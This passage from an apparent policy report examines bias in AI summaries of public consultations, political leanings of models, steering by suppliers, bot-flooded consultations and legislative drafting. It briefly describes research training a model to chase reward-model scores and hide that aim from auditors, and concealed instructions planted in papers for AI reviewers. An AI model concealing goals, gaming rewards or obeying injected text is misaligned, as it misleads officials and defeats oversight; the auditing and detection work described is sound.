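This complicates Kim and colleagues' advice. They point out that an agency choosing a model also chooses a level of unequal treatment, and that FedRAMP, the US government's approval process for cloud services, checks security but not fairness. By their measure, the gap between the jobs was smallest for Google's models, at about 0.9%, and largest for Anthropic's, at about 1.3%. Yet one of the Google models changed its summaries the most when given any name and job. An agency's choice would depend on which of these two effects it wanted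 to avoid.

The gap between the jobs was larger for badly written comments. Kim and colleagues suggest that a low-status job and a weak text may reinforce each other. But weak comments also tended to be short (78 of the 86 classed as non-substantive were), and a job title makes up more of a short summary than of a long one. The inserted job title could therefore also explain the larger gap.

A simple check would be to delete the names and jobs from the summaries and score them again, but Kim and colleagues do not report doing this. Without that check, the 1% figure probably overstates how much of the vendor's argument the models lost.

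### Race, gender and spelling

Race had no consistent effect. Summaries differed slightly in sentiment and length between racial groups, but these differences did not recur under the other two prompts and depended heavily on which names were used. Summaries for Darnell Washington changed more than those for Tamika Jefferson, for example, although both names were meant to suggest a Black writer. Kim and colleagues think the models may have reacted to particular words, since "Washington" is also the name of a city and a president. Gender had no detectable effect on any measure.

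These results are less reassuring than they look, because the study could measure the effect of a job much more precisely than that of race or gender. Every name appeared with both jobs, so the researchers could compare Mary Miller the analyst with Mary Miller the vendor. Comparing races meant comparing different names, with only four for each race. Similarity was 0.015 lower for Asian names than for white ones, a larger gap than the one between the jobs, but with so few names it could easily be chance. The researchers' Bayesian analysis counts strongly against any effect of race, but it treats more than 46,000 summaries as separate pieces of evidence even though they used only 16 names.

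The same design weakens one argument for the occupation effect. Kim and colleagues report that the effect changed by 0% when they modeled each name separately, and conclude that it did not depend on the name. But every name appeared equally often with both jobs, so the average gap between the jobs has to stay the same however the analysis handles names. In a separate exploratory test, the gap did seem to vary with race.

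The summaries barely changed when the researchers added about two spelling and grammar mistakes per 100 words to the 94 weakest comments. DSIT had also found that such mistakes mattered little when it tested Consult's theme generation on synthetic responses. Typing in a hurry on a phone therefore probably has little effect on how a response is summarized. Kim and colleagues expect the same for people writing in a second language, but the test with two mistakes per 100 words is weaker evidence for this, because such writers make about seven per 100 words in research they cite.

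The quality of the argument mattered far more than anything else in the study. On a five-point scale of writing quality, a comment that scored one point higher had a summary about 0.094 closer to the original, nine times the gap between the jobs. Some of this effect is reasonable, because a vague comment contains little for a model to preserve. But people who can't express a good point clearly are still at a greater disadvantage than people who mention a low-status job.

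### What a gap of 1% could mean

An average loss of 1% per comment stays at 1% when a model processes 50,000 comments. But the loss always falls on the same kind of person, so it doesn't cancel out as random errors would.

Whether the loss matters depends on how it is spread across summaries. If every street vendor's summary uses slightly different words, officials lose nothing. But the average would be the same if 69 out of 70 summaries were unaffected and the last one lost almost everything. For about 70 of 5,000 respondents in low-status jobs, the summary would then omit almost everything they said. Officials would still see any argument that hundreds of others had made, but they might never see one that only one person had raised.

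Kim and colleagues give one example of such a loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized a document in detail when it had no name attached. When the same text was attributed to Mary Miller, a street vendor, the model gave her name and job and added that the text contained no further substantive feedback. Similarity fell by 0.71. However, the document appears to be a page from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in which the EPA announces draft evaluations of chemicals. If an official notice was submitted instead of a comment, the model was arguably correct to say that Miller had offered no feedback. The example also compares the vendor with an anonymous writer, so it does not show that a financial analyst would have fared better.

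The differences the researchers found were typically minor rephrasings and slightly softer wording. That makes the harmless explanation more likely for most comments, but counting the severe losses for each job would give better evidence than describing a typical case.

Agencies could avoid the problem by removing names and jobs before a model sees the comments. Removing names loses little, but people in real consultations often mention their job to explain how they know something. Without the job, the volunteer firefighter's submission reads as an odd complaint about private cars. The study could treat occupation as irrelevant only because the two jobs it used had no bearing on the rules.

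It also covered only one step, in which each model summarized a single comment at a time. Agencies may summarize comments in batches and then summarize the summaries, and nobody has measured whether small differences would accumulate or fade.

### Rebuilding each speaker from the summary

When many people contribute different texts to one summary, researchers can't hold the text constant. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, developed a way to measure how well a single summary treats each of them. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Their method has three steps:

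1. A model summarizes the whole debate.
2. A second model, Qwen3, receives only the summary and a speaker's name. It writes down the issue, position, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that person.
3. Software compares this reconstruction with the original speech.

The comparison uses BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. Low recall means parts of the speech have no match in the reconstruction, which indicates omission. Low precision means parts of the reconstruction have no support in the speech, which indicates misstatement. If the summary omits a speaker, the researchers set recall to 0 and precision to 1, because the summary leaves out everything the speaker said but misstates none of it.

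An invented debate about office snacks shows why this is necessary. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would prefer pastries.

| Summary of the debate | Score when comparing the whole texts | Average score speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Swaps John's and Paul's opinions | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Leaves out Ringo | 0.71 | 0.51 |
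| Correct, but in different words | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Comparing whole texts scores a summary that reverses two people's positions above an accurate paraphrase. Scoring each speaker separately ranks the paraphrase slightly higher, but still penalizes wording that differs from the original.

The reconstruction step seems reliable. Three people checked what Qwen3 had extracted for 30 speakers and judged 96% of it accurate and complete. However, if a summary includes an argument without naming the speaker who made it, the speaker scores as badly as if the argument were missing. Government departments usually write "some respondents" in their summaries, so they could use the method only on summaries that identify contributors, such as those of submissions from organizations.

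### Early speakers, late speakers and the middle

Cunningham and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarized every debate in several ways. The researchers then fitted a curve to the scores:

log(score / (1 − score)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. The squared term lets the curve dip in the middle. For Claude Sonnet 4, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x². This gives a score of 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for one in the middle and 0.22 for the last. The table shows the scores calculated from the published coefficients for all five models, first for ordinary summaries and then for summaries made with a method the researchers designed to treat speakers more equally.

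| Model | Ordinary summary: first, middle, last speaker | Layered summary: first, middle, last speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The Claude models favored early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late ones and left out many people in the middle. GPT-5 had by far the weakest order effect. These differences are much larger than any Kim and colleagues found for jobs, although the two studies use different scores.

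Some of the pattern may come from the debates themselves. The researchers kept the speeches in their original order, and the members who open a parliamentary debate often have a special role, such as presenting the committee's report, so a good human summary might also give them more space. This can't be the whole explanation, because the five models favored different parts of the same debates. Shuffling the speeches would show how much of the pattern is due to position alone.

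Instructing the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the order bias in any of them. It also made GPT-5's summaries worse for all speakers. The coefficients imply that the score of a speaker in the middle fell from 0.42 to about 0.28. Perhaps the model mentioned more people and said less about each, but the researchers did not examine this.

Summarizing each speech separately before combining them worked better, but only with a second layer of summaries. In the simpler version, the model writes structured notes on each speech and then summarizes the notes. This significantly reduced the order effect only in GPT-5, which had little to begin with, and made the effect worse in the two small models. Phi-4's predicted score for the last speaker rose to 0.55, while the score for the middle stayed at 0.08. The version with the second layer, shown in the table,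 flattened the curve in all five models.

Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries became fairer mainly by serving early speakers less well. The first speaker's score fell by 0.09, while the middle speaker's rose by only 0.03. Summaries from Phi-4 and Gemma 3 remained poor for all speakers. A department that measured only the gap between speakers could mistake a uniformly bad summary for a good one.

### Language and party

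The European debates took place in many languages, so the researchers could also test whether a speaker's language affected how the summaries treated them. They had the models summarize each debate twice, once from the official English translation and once from the original multilingual transcript. They used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a rough estimate of how much of that language the models had seen in training.

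Speakers of less common languages scored lower in both cases, though speaking order mattered more. The researchers had expected the penalty to disappear with the official translations, because the models then read only English. They suggest that the translations had lost something, since the Parliament often translated speeches from smaller languages into a more common one first, and then into English.

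The measurement could also be responsible, because the software compared an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using an embedding model that works less well for smaller languages. A perfect summary of a Maltese speech might therefore score lower than an equally good summary of an English one. Comparing the reconstruction with the official translation would help separate these explanations. The study shows a consistent disadvantage but not where it arises. Governments that consult in several languages have little other evidence, and the audit of Canada's AI consultation left out the French responses.

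The summaries also favored left-of-center parties. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for speaking order and compared seven party groups, using the largest, the center-right European People's Party, as the reference.

- Both Claude models represented left-of-center speakers more fully.
- Phi-4 did the same, but this became visible only with layered summaries. Its ordinary summaries ignored too many speakers for a comparison between parties.
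- Gemma 3's ordinary summaries had the same problem, and the researchers do not report a left-of-center advantage for its layered ones.
- They do not report one for GPT-5 either.

The researchers plot the party scores in charts but give no figures for the size of the advantage in each model, so it is hard to say how much it would matter to a reader. Left-of-center speakers had higher recall, meaning more of what they said reached the summary, while the other parties were disadvantaged mainly by omission. The precision scores cannot show whether the models also misquoted those parties more, because a speaker left out of the summary automatically receives a perfect score.

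A political leaning in the models could produce this result, but so could differences between the speeches. The party analysis adjusts for speaking order but not for language or speech length. If one party had more members who spoke smaller languages, some of the language penalty would appear as a party gap. If left-of-center members made more concrete proposals, their speeches would fit the reconstruction's headings better. A stronger test would give the models matched speeches that argue for opposite policies in the same style.

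### Conflicting evidence on order

The research behind DeliberationBank, a collection of American opinions and ratings of summaries, seems to contradict the finding on order. When the researchers directly tested whether order mattered, they found no meaningful effect. Yet the early abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* says that language models risk "exhibiting bias with respect to the input order", and the introduction to a later version still lists sensitivity to order among its findings.

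For that test, GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model summarized 500 and then 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI in people's lives. The automatic judge scored how well the summaries represented the opinion at each position in the list. The researchers averaged the scores in groups of 20 positions and saw no steady rise or fall from the beginning of the list to the end.

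The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of their disagreement. In a list of 1,000 opinions about tariffs, hundreds of people say that prices will rise. If the model overlooks the one at position 500, the summary still represents that person's view because it includes the same view from someone else. In a European debate of about 25 speeches, the reconstruction method counts a speaker's views only if the summary attributes them to that speaker by name. A model could therefore neglect the middle of both texts equally but score poorly only on the debate.

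The choice of models may also matter. GPT-5 had the weakest order effect in the European study, and one of the two models in the DeliberationBank test was a smaller version of GPT-5. The results for GPT-5 and its smaller version are therefore fairly consistent. The strongest effects came from the Claude models and the small open ones, none of which were included in the DeliberationBank test.

Finally, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* looks for a consistent upward or downward trend, whereas the European curves often dip in the middle and recover. A moderate dip could be hard to see among the fluctuations, especially since the judge's scores agree only moderately with people's.

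In a large consultation, the order of responses is therefore unlikely to affect whether the summary includes a common view. It could still determine whether the summary includes a point that only one person makes, since the model won't find that point in any other response. Neither study tested this. CAT shuffles the responses between runs, which should give such a point more than one chance of being included.

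## Model leanings and deliberate steering

No one instructed the models summarizing the European debates to favor left-of-center speakers. If the models caused that difference, it came from how their developers built them. Officials, suppliers and people who respond to consultations can also deliberately steer a model.

### Where a model's leanings come from

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model picks up grammar, facts and opinions from that text, and people who write a lot online influence it more than people who don't. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave small models extra training on news and social media posts from the American left or right. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved toward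 the side whose text they were trained on.

The developer then adjusts the model using human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the main model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on about 1,500 survey questions. Models trained only to predict text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people.

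Developers increasingly have another model do the rating. This is cheaper, but any leaning in the rater can pass to the model it rates. Even a rater that only rewards truth may have a political leaning. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) found that reward models trained to prefer true statements to false ones tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The effect was strongest on climate, energy and labor unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Some political claims may be better supported by evidence, but the pattern could also come from how the training examples were worded.

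Developers also write principles for the model to follow and use them in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. A principle that suits a chatbot can distort a consultation summary. For example, a model trained to present both sides of a political question might summarize a set of submissions and insert a counterargument that none of them made.

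Finally, the operator of a product built on a model can give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which it receives before the user's text. Users usually can't see the system prompt, and the operator can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

### Opinions and other people's text

A model asked whether it supports a lower speed limit has only its training to draw on. When it summarizes ten submissions on the subject, the submissions supply the content, and the model decides what to keep and how to word it. A leaning therefore has less room to affect a summary than an opinion, but is also harder to notice there.

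Some evidence links models' political leanings to how they classify and summarize text. When Feng and colleagues had their partisan models classify other people's posts, the left-leaning models were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and the right-leaning ones were better at detecting it against white people and men. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) found that several models' summaries of American news articles shifted toward Democratic positions, most clearly on gun control and healthcare.

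A model's stated opinions are therefore a reason to test its summaries, though they can't stand in for the test. The partisan models were small and deliberately trained on one-sided text, so the link between opinions and summaries is probably weaker in commercial models. A political score may also measure the wrong thing. Canada's summaries of its AI consultation softened the views of people who distrusted AI, and such people can be on the left or the right. A model could be balanced between Democrats and Republicans and still favor moderate, official-sounding opinions over angry ones in its summaries.

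### Measurements of political leaning

In the largest independent study, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans make about 180,000 judgments of the answers. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant and Google's the weakest. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

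Readers' perceptions of slant matter for public trust, but they do not show whether an answer was wrong, because people may see a slant in an accurate statement that one party dislikes.

IssueBench, a 2025 benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, is closer to ordinary use. It contains 2.49 million requests for writing help, such as drafting a blog post, based on real users' wording and covering 212 political issues. Each model tended to take the same side of an issue across many kinds of request, and different companies' models took similar sides. On the issues where a comparison was possible, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

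The laboratories' own tests give a more favorable picture. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A grading model looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
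- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason.

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Emotionally charged prompts caused most of the remaining bias, and charged liberal prompts caused more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political work, because most ChatGPT responses are about recipes, code and other nonpolitical subjects.

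In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay supporting the Democratic approach to healthcare and one supporting the Republican approach. Claude then graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful.

| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
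| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

A company has a conflict of interest when it uses its own model to grade its own model, although two competitors' models scored higher here. As a grader, GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, more often than human graders agreed with each other. All these models now have successors, so the ranking is of little use to a department choosing one today. The method is still useful because it tests how a model handles requests rather than which party it prefers.

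Results were far more lopsided in a 2026 test that made models choose between candidates in the US midterm elections. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of answers and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to a brief notice in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its programming interface, which does not behave like ChatGPT. The result is still relevant to government departments, because software for analyzing consultations normally reaches a model through such an interface.

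### Questionnaires and the neutral midpoint

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into an extreme score, because a model that slightly favors one candidate every time will pick that candidate in 100% of answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using a popular online quiz that places people on a political map. Models often declined to choose when the researchers allowed them to. Their answers also changed when the researchers forced the choice in a different way, changed the wording slightly, or let the models answer freely. A model's position on the map therefore depends as much on the test as on the model.

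Treating a political midpoint as neutral also has problems. The American political center differs from the British or Canadian one, and it moves over time. On questions of fact, a position halfway between two parties may be false. Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, since developers can't avoid choices about data and wording. They think developers can still approximate neutrality, for example by presenting several reasonable views or declining to take a side.

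A consultation summary should accurately reflect the submissions, including the rare ones, which usually means not aiming for the midpoint between the two sides. If four in five respondents support a proposal, a summary that makes both sides look equally popular misleads the minister.

### Steering by officials and suppliers

Officials can steer a model most easily because they write the prompt. A prompt such as "Summarize respondents' concerns about how to implement the policy" leaves out everyone who opposes the policy itself, and an official might write it without meaning to mislead. Like removing a theme from the list, this is the official's choice and not hidden value injection, but a minister who never sees the prompt is no better informed than if the model had introduced the slant. Publishing the prompts with the summary would let outsiders check them.

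Suppliers can steer a model through the system prompt. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised tighter review of changes and began publishing its prompts.

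The public noticed the Grok incident because the results were absurd. If a model were instructed to describe objections to AI regulation slightly less fully, its summary would show no such obvious sign. Suppliers can have a motive to steer summaries this way, as the fathers who challenged the UK's online safety consultation argued. There is no public evidence that a supplier has steered a consultation summary, and the Grok incident involved the chatbot on X, not a version sold to governments.

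A supplier, or an employee acting alone, could also train a preference into the model itself, which publishing the system prompt would not reveal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested whether investigators could find such a preference. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this made its answers worse for users. They gave it fictional research describing dozens of quirks in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it not to reveal its aim.

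Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that found it could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, where the fictional research provided a strong clue. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

Most government departments are in the fourth team's position when they rent a commercial model. Their task is easier, though, because they only need to know whether the model distorts submissions, and they can test that without discovering why. But a general test could easily miss a preference that appears on only one subject. The experiment also involved a single model, and the investigators knew there was something to find. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator later worked on the same problem and identified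 the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs.

### Flooding a consultation

People outside government can change a summary by changing what goes into it. In the best-documented case, the UK's 2023 vaping consultation, the health department judged 76% of the responses fraudulent. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that automated programs submitted 90,835 responses, which left 27,921 to analyze.

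Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath investigated the department's figure in a study for the journal *Tobacco Control*, using the published reports and data they obtained under freedom of information law. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the study as the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a health consultation.

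Bot Mutiny reports that all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions. More than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and just as many said they had heard about the consultation on social media. Maani and Gilmore calculated that if the department had counted every response, the result would have changed from roughly 80% support for the restrictions to 81.3% opposition.

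The department had noticed that the answers did not fit the route a person would take through the online form. Many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. But the department would not release the technical data behind this judgment, so Maani and Gilmore could not check it. A few of the 90,835 may be genuine people, although the near-perfect uniformity of the answers makes a large error unlikely.

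Maani and Gilmore could not attribute the responses to anybody. They write that the scale and consistency of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point to the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to influence consultations. The study does not identify the technology used. The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but a simple script could have ticked the same boxes.

None of the flagged responses contained free text, so a language model summarizing the written answers would not have processed them. The threat in 2023 was to the percentages. Organizers can manipulate written answers too, but they used to need large numbers of people to do it. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual responses to a consultation on vaping contained text from an industry campaign's template. Software can easily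 find a shared template, but it will have more trouble with thousands of answers that a language model has worded differently.

Such a campaign would defeat most of the accuracy checks used on consultation tools. The planted argument really is in the submissions, so a model that reports it as common is summarizing them accurately. Officials have to detect the campaign before the analysis begins. They can also limit the damage by judging arguments on their merits instead of counting them. Stricter identity checks would help, but Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos warned that every barrier to bots makes it harder for real people to take part.

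Officials can also ask about motives. The vaping consultation required respondents to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. Under an international treaty on tobacco control, the UK government summarized their views but did not consider them when deciding the policy. It said so openly, so readers could see which views had not counted towards the decision. But people running a covert campaign are unlikely to answer such a question honestly.

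A submission can also contain text meant only for the model, asking it to treat the submission favorably. In science, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) found concealed instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers. Developers try to train models to analyze such text rather than obey it, but this does not always work. Officials can use software to find text that a human reader would not see, and can compare suspicious submissions with the model's summaries of them.

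### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

The United States has tried to control language models' political leanings through government contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

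Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The requirements cover any language model an agency buys, for any use, so they should apply to the commercial models inside tools for analyzing public comments. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to follow the principles there too.

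| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the order |
| December 11, 2025 | Vought tells agencies to put the principles into new contracts |
| March 11, 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies |
| October 19, 2026 | A standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) takes effect |
| October 20, 2026 | The Pentagon issues its own guidance and contract templates |
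| December 2027 | Vought's memo lapses unless the office extends it |

The GSA, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, softened its clause after companies objected. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments have mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend them at any time. Contractors must also report any change that materially increases bias within seven days, which would presumably include a new system prompt like Grok's.

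The clause is a temporary policy that the GSA can use until it completes a formal rule. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier critics were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's memo treats compliance as mandatory and gives purchasing staff standard wording for enforcing the principles.

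The White House argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but has an obligation not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". A buyer is entitled to set conditions, and an agency that relies on a model's summaries has good reason to ask what instructions the supplier has given the model. The exception for judgments the user can see is also sensible, because it limits the rule to hidden judgments and leaves officials free to request a partisan argument.

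The most obvious objection is that the order itself is not neutral. Its only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the administration opposes. Suppliers could reasonably conclude that a model that leans one way will get them into more trouble than a model that leans the other. Vought's restatement of the principle leaves out the example, but the order still contains it.

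Companies object that they cannot promise what the rules require. An association of contractors told the GSA that firms that only operate someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality, and Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for a third party's system. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, also reports complaints that the principles were too vague. The move to "reasonable efforts" addresses much of this but makes the duty harder to enforce.

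Others think the rules are too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that Vought's memo lets suppliers evaluate their own models and requires changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok also notes that the administration kept expanding its use of Grok after civil society groups complained that the model was not neutral. Hickok further objects that complaints about biased answers go to the supplier, but this is only partly right, because the memo also requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report such answers. The GSA's right to run tests addresses some of the concern about self-evaluation, if the GSA uses it.

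For consultations, the biggest weakness is in what agencies must ask for. Vought's memo requires them to request at least a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and evaluation, user guides and a way to give feedback. They may also request system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes made by resellers if they think they need them. An agency could therefore follow the rules without learning what hidden instructions its model receives.

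The memo's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics. A supplier's model could pass that test and still drop every rare argument from a set of comments. Under the rules, visibility also depends on what the "end user" can see. When an agency analyst runs the model, the analyst is presumably the end user and may be able to read all of the supplier's instructions. The agency head who receives the summary is not the end user, and the people who sent the comments are even further removed from the model.

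## Drafting offices and fidelity to instructions

Ministers and legislators depended on other people's wording long before language models existed. Few of them can tell which words in a clause settle a question of policy, so the specialist lawyers in drafting offices work under rules about who decides what. A government could hold a language model to the same rules.

### From policy to clause

In the UK, a government bill starts with a decision by ministers. Officials and lawyers in the department then write drafting instructions for the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which assigns at least two of its lawyers to the bill. According to the Office's guide for departments, *Working with Parliamentary Counsel* (2011), the instructions should describe the existing law, what is wrong with it, and the proposed remedy with the reasons for it. They should also cover repeals, start dates and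 what happens during the changeover.

Garth Thornton, an eminent legislative drafter, divided the drafter's own work into five stages, which Xanthaki (2013), in *Legislative drafting*, lists. For the invented plan to lower the speed limit on residential streets, they might look like this:

1. Understanding the proposal: the drafter finds out what the ministry wants to achieve and why.
2. Analyzing the proposal: the drafter works out how it fits existing law, such as who can already set speed limits.
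3. Designing the law: the drafter chooses a structure, perhaps one national limit with exceptions, or a power for each town to set its own.
4. Composing and developing the draft: the drafter writes the clauses and revises them.
5. Verifying the draft: the drafter tests the text against awkward cases and checks every cross-reference.

*Criticisms of the Legislative Drafting Process and Suggested Reforms in Sierra Leone* (Kobba, 2008) describes the scheme as a way to get better laws. The drafter writes no clauses until the fourth stage. In practice the stages overlap, because a British bill always goes through several rounds of drafting. In each round the drafter sends the department a draft. The department considers it, may consult people outside government, and sends back comments, which become instructions for the next draft.

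### Who decides policy

The U.S. House of Representatives has had its present Office of the Legislative Counsel since 1970. The United States Code's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2022) defines the office's purpose as helping the House achieve a "clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies". The office must stay impartial on policy and may not argue for or against a bill unless the Speaker or a committee asks about a proposal that affects the office itself. Its communications with members and committees have the same confidentiality as those between a lawyer and a client. The Speaker must choose its head without regard to party.

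Any member can ask for a draft, so the office may write a bill for one member and an amendment that guts it for another. In 2014, Sandra Strokoff, then head of the office, told a House subcommittee that its goal was to produce drafts that accurately reflect the member's objectives, are legally sufficient to carry them out, and are as clear as circumstances allow. Budget Counsel reproduces her testimony.

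The UK office works for the government, not for individual members. Under its guide, an act should implement policy "in the manner intended by Ministers", so a drafter can depart from the wording of the instructions if other words would serve the ministers' intention better. On policy itself, the drafter's default position is "cautious detachment". When there is a real choice, even over a technical detail such as how to enforce a duty, the drafter sets out the options and the department decides. If a drafter notices a situation that the instructions overlook, the department also decides whether the law should cover it.

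Besides serving the department that instructs them, British drafters must protect the coherence of the statute book, brief the government's law officers on matters such as retrospective laws, and be candid with parliamentary officials. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel acknowledges that these duties can conflict with what a department wants. A drafter who objects to an instruction on these grounds is still being faithful, because the department hears the objection and can respond.

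Departments, in turn, should explain their intentions in enough detail that the drafter need not "improvise on policy matters", admit what compromises they have made, say why they rejected simpler options, and read each draft critically. Another drafting office's guide to written instructions, listed by the parliamentary library Agora, is mostly a checklist of matters to cover.

### A clause about pineapple drinks

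*Legislative drafting* (2026), a fictional example on the UK government's website, shows what happens when instructions are incomplete. A department has read studies suggesting that fizzy pineapple drinks may harm some people, and it wants to know how popular the drinks are before considering restrictions. In eight short paragraphs, it asks for a law requiring vendors in England to report their yearly sales to a regulator, with a penalty of up to £2,000 for those who don't.

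The drafter sends back a clause with seven subsections and a letter that is longer than the instructions and the clause together. These are some of the points in it:

| Instructions | Draft clause | What the drafter writes back |
|---|---|---|
| "Vendors" must report | Covers sales to the public and to other businesses | You want to know what the public drinks, so should wholesalers be exempt? |
| "Pineapple-flavoured" drinks | Includes artificial flavor | The studies seem to concern real pineapple. Should the clause cover only that? |
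| Report the number of drinks and the volume | Volume only | Is a two-liter bottle one drink or several? |
| Exempt a business with turnover under £1 million that year | The same | A business won't know at the start of the year whether it must report. Would an earlier year be better? |
| No deadline | Two months after the year ends | Tell me if you want something different. |
| Nothing on the form of the report | The regulator may specify it | You didn't ask for this, but it might be useful. |
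| Nothing on appeals | Nothing | Parliament is likely to expect a right of appeal. What do you want? |

Where the instructions don't cover the deadline and the form of the report, the drafter fills the gap provisionally and tells the department. The regulator's power to specify the form is an insertion, since it appears in no instruction, but the department can see it and strike it out, so it isn't hidden value injection. For appeals, which affect people's rights, the drafter leaves the gap open and asks the department.

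The instructions are also broader than the department's reasons for them. They cover all vendors, although the department is only curious about the public, and all flavorings, although the studies were about pineapples. The drafter keeps the broad wording for now and puts the instructions next to the reasons, rather than quietly narrowing the clause to fit.

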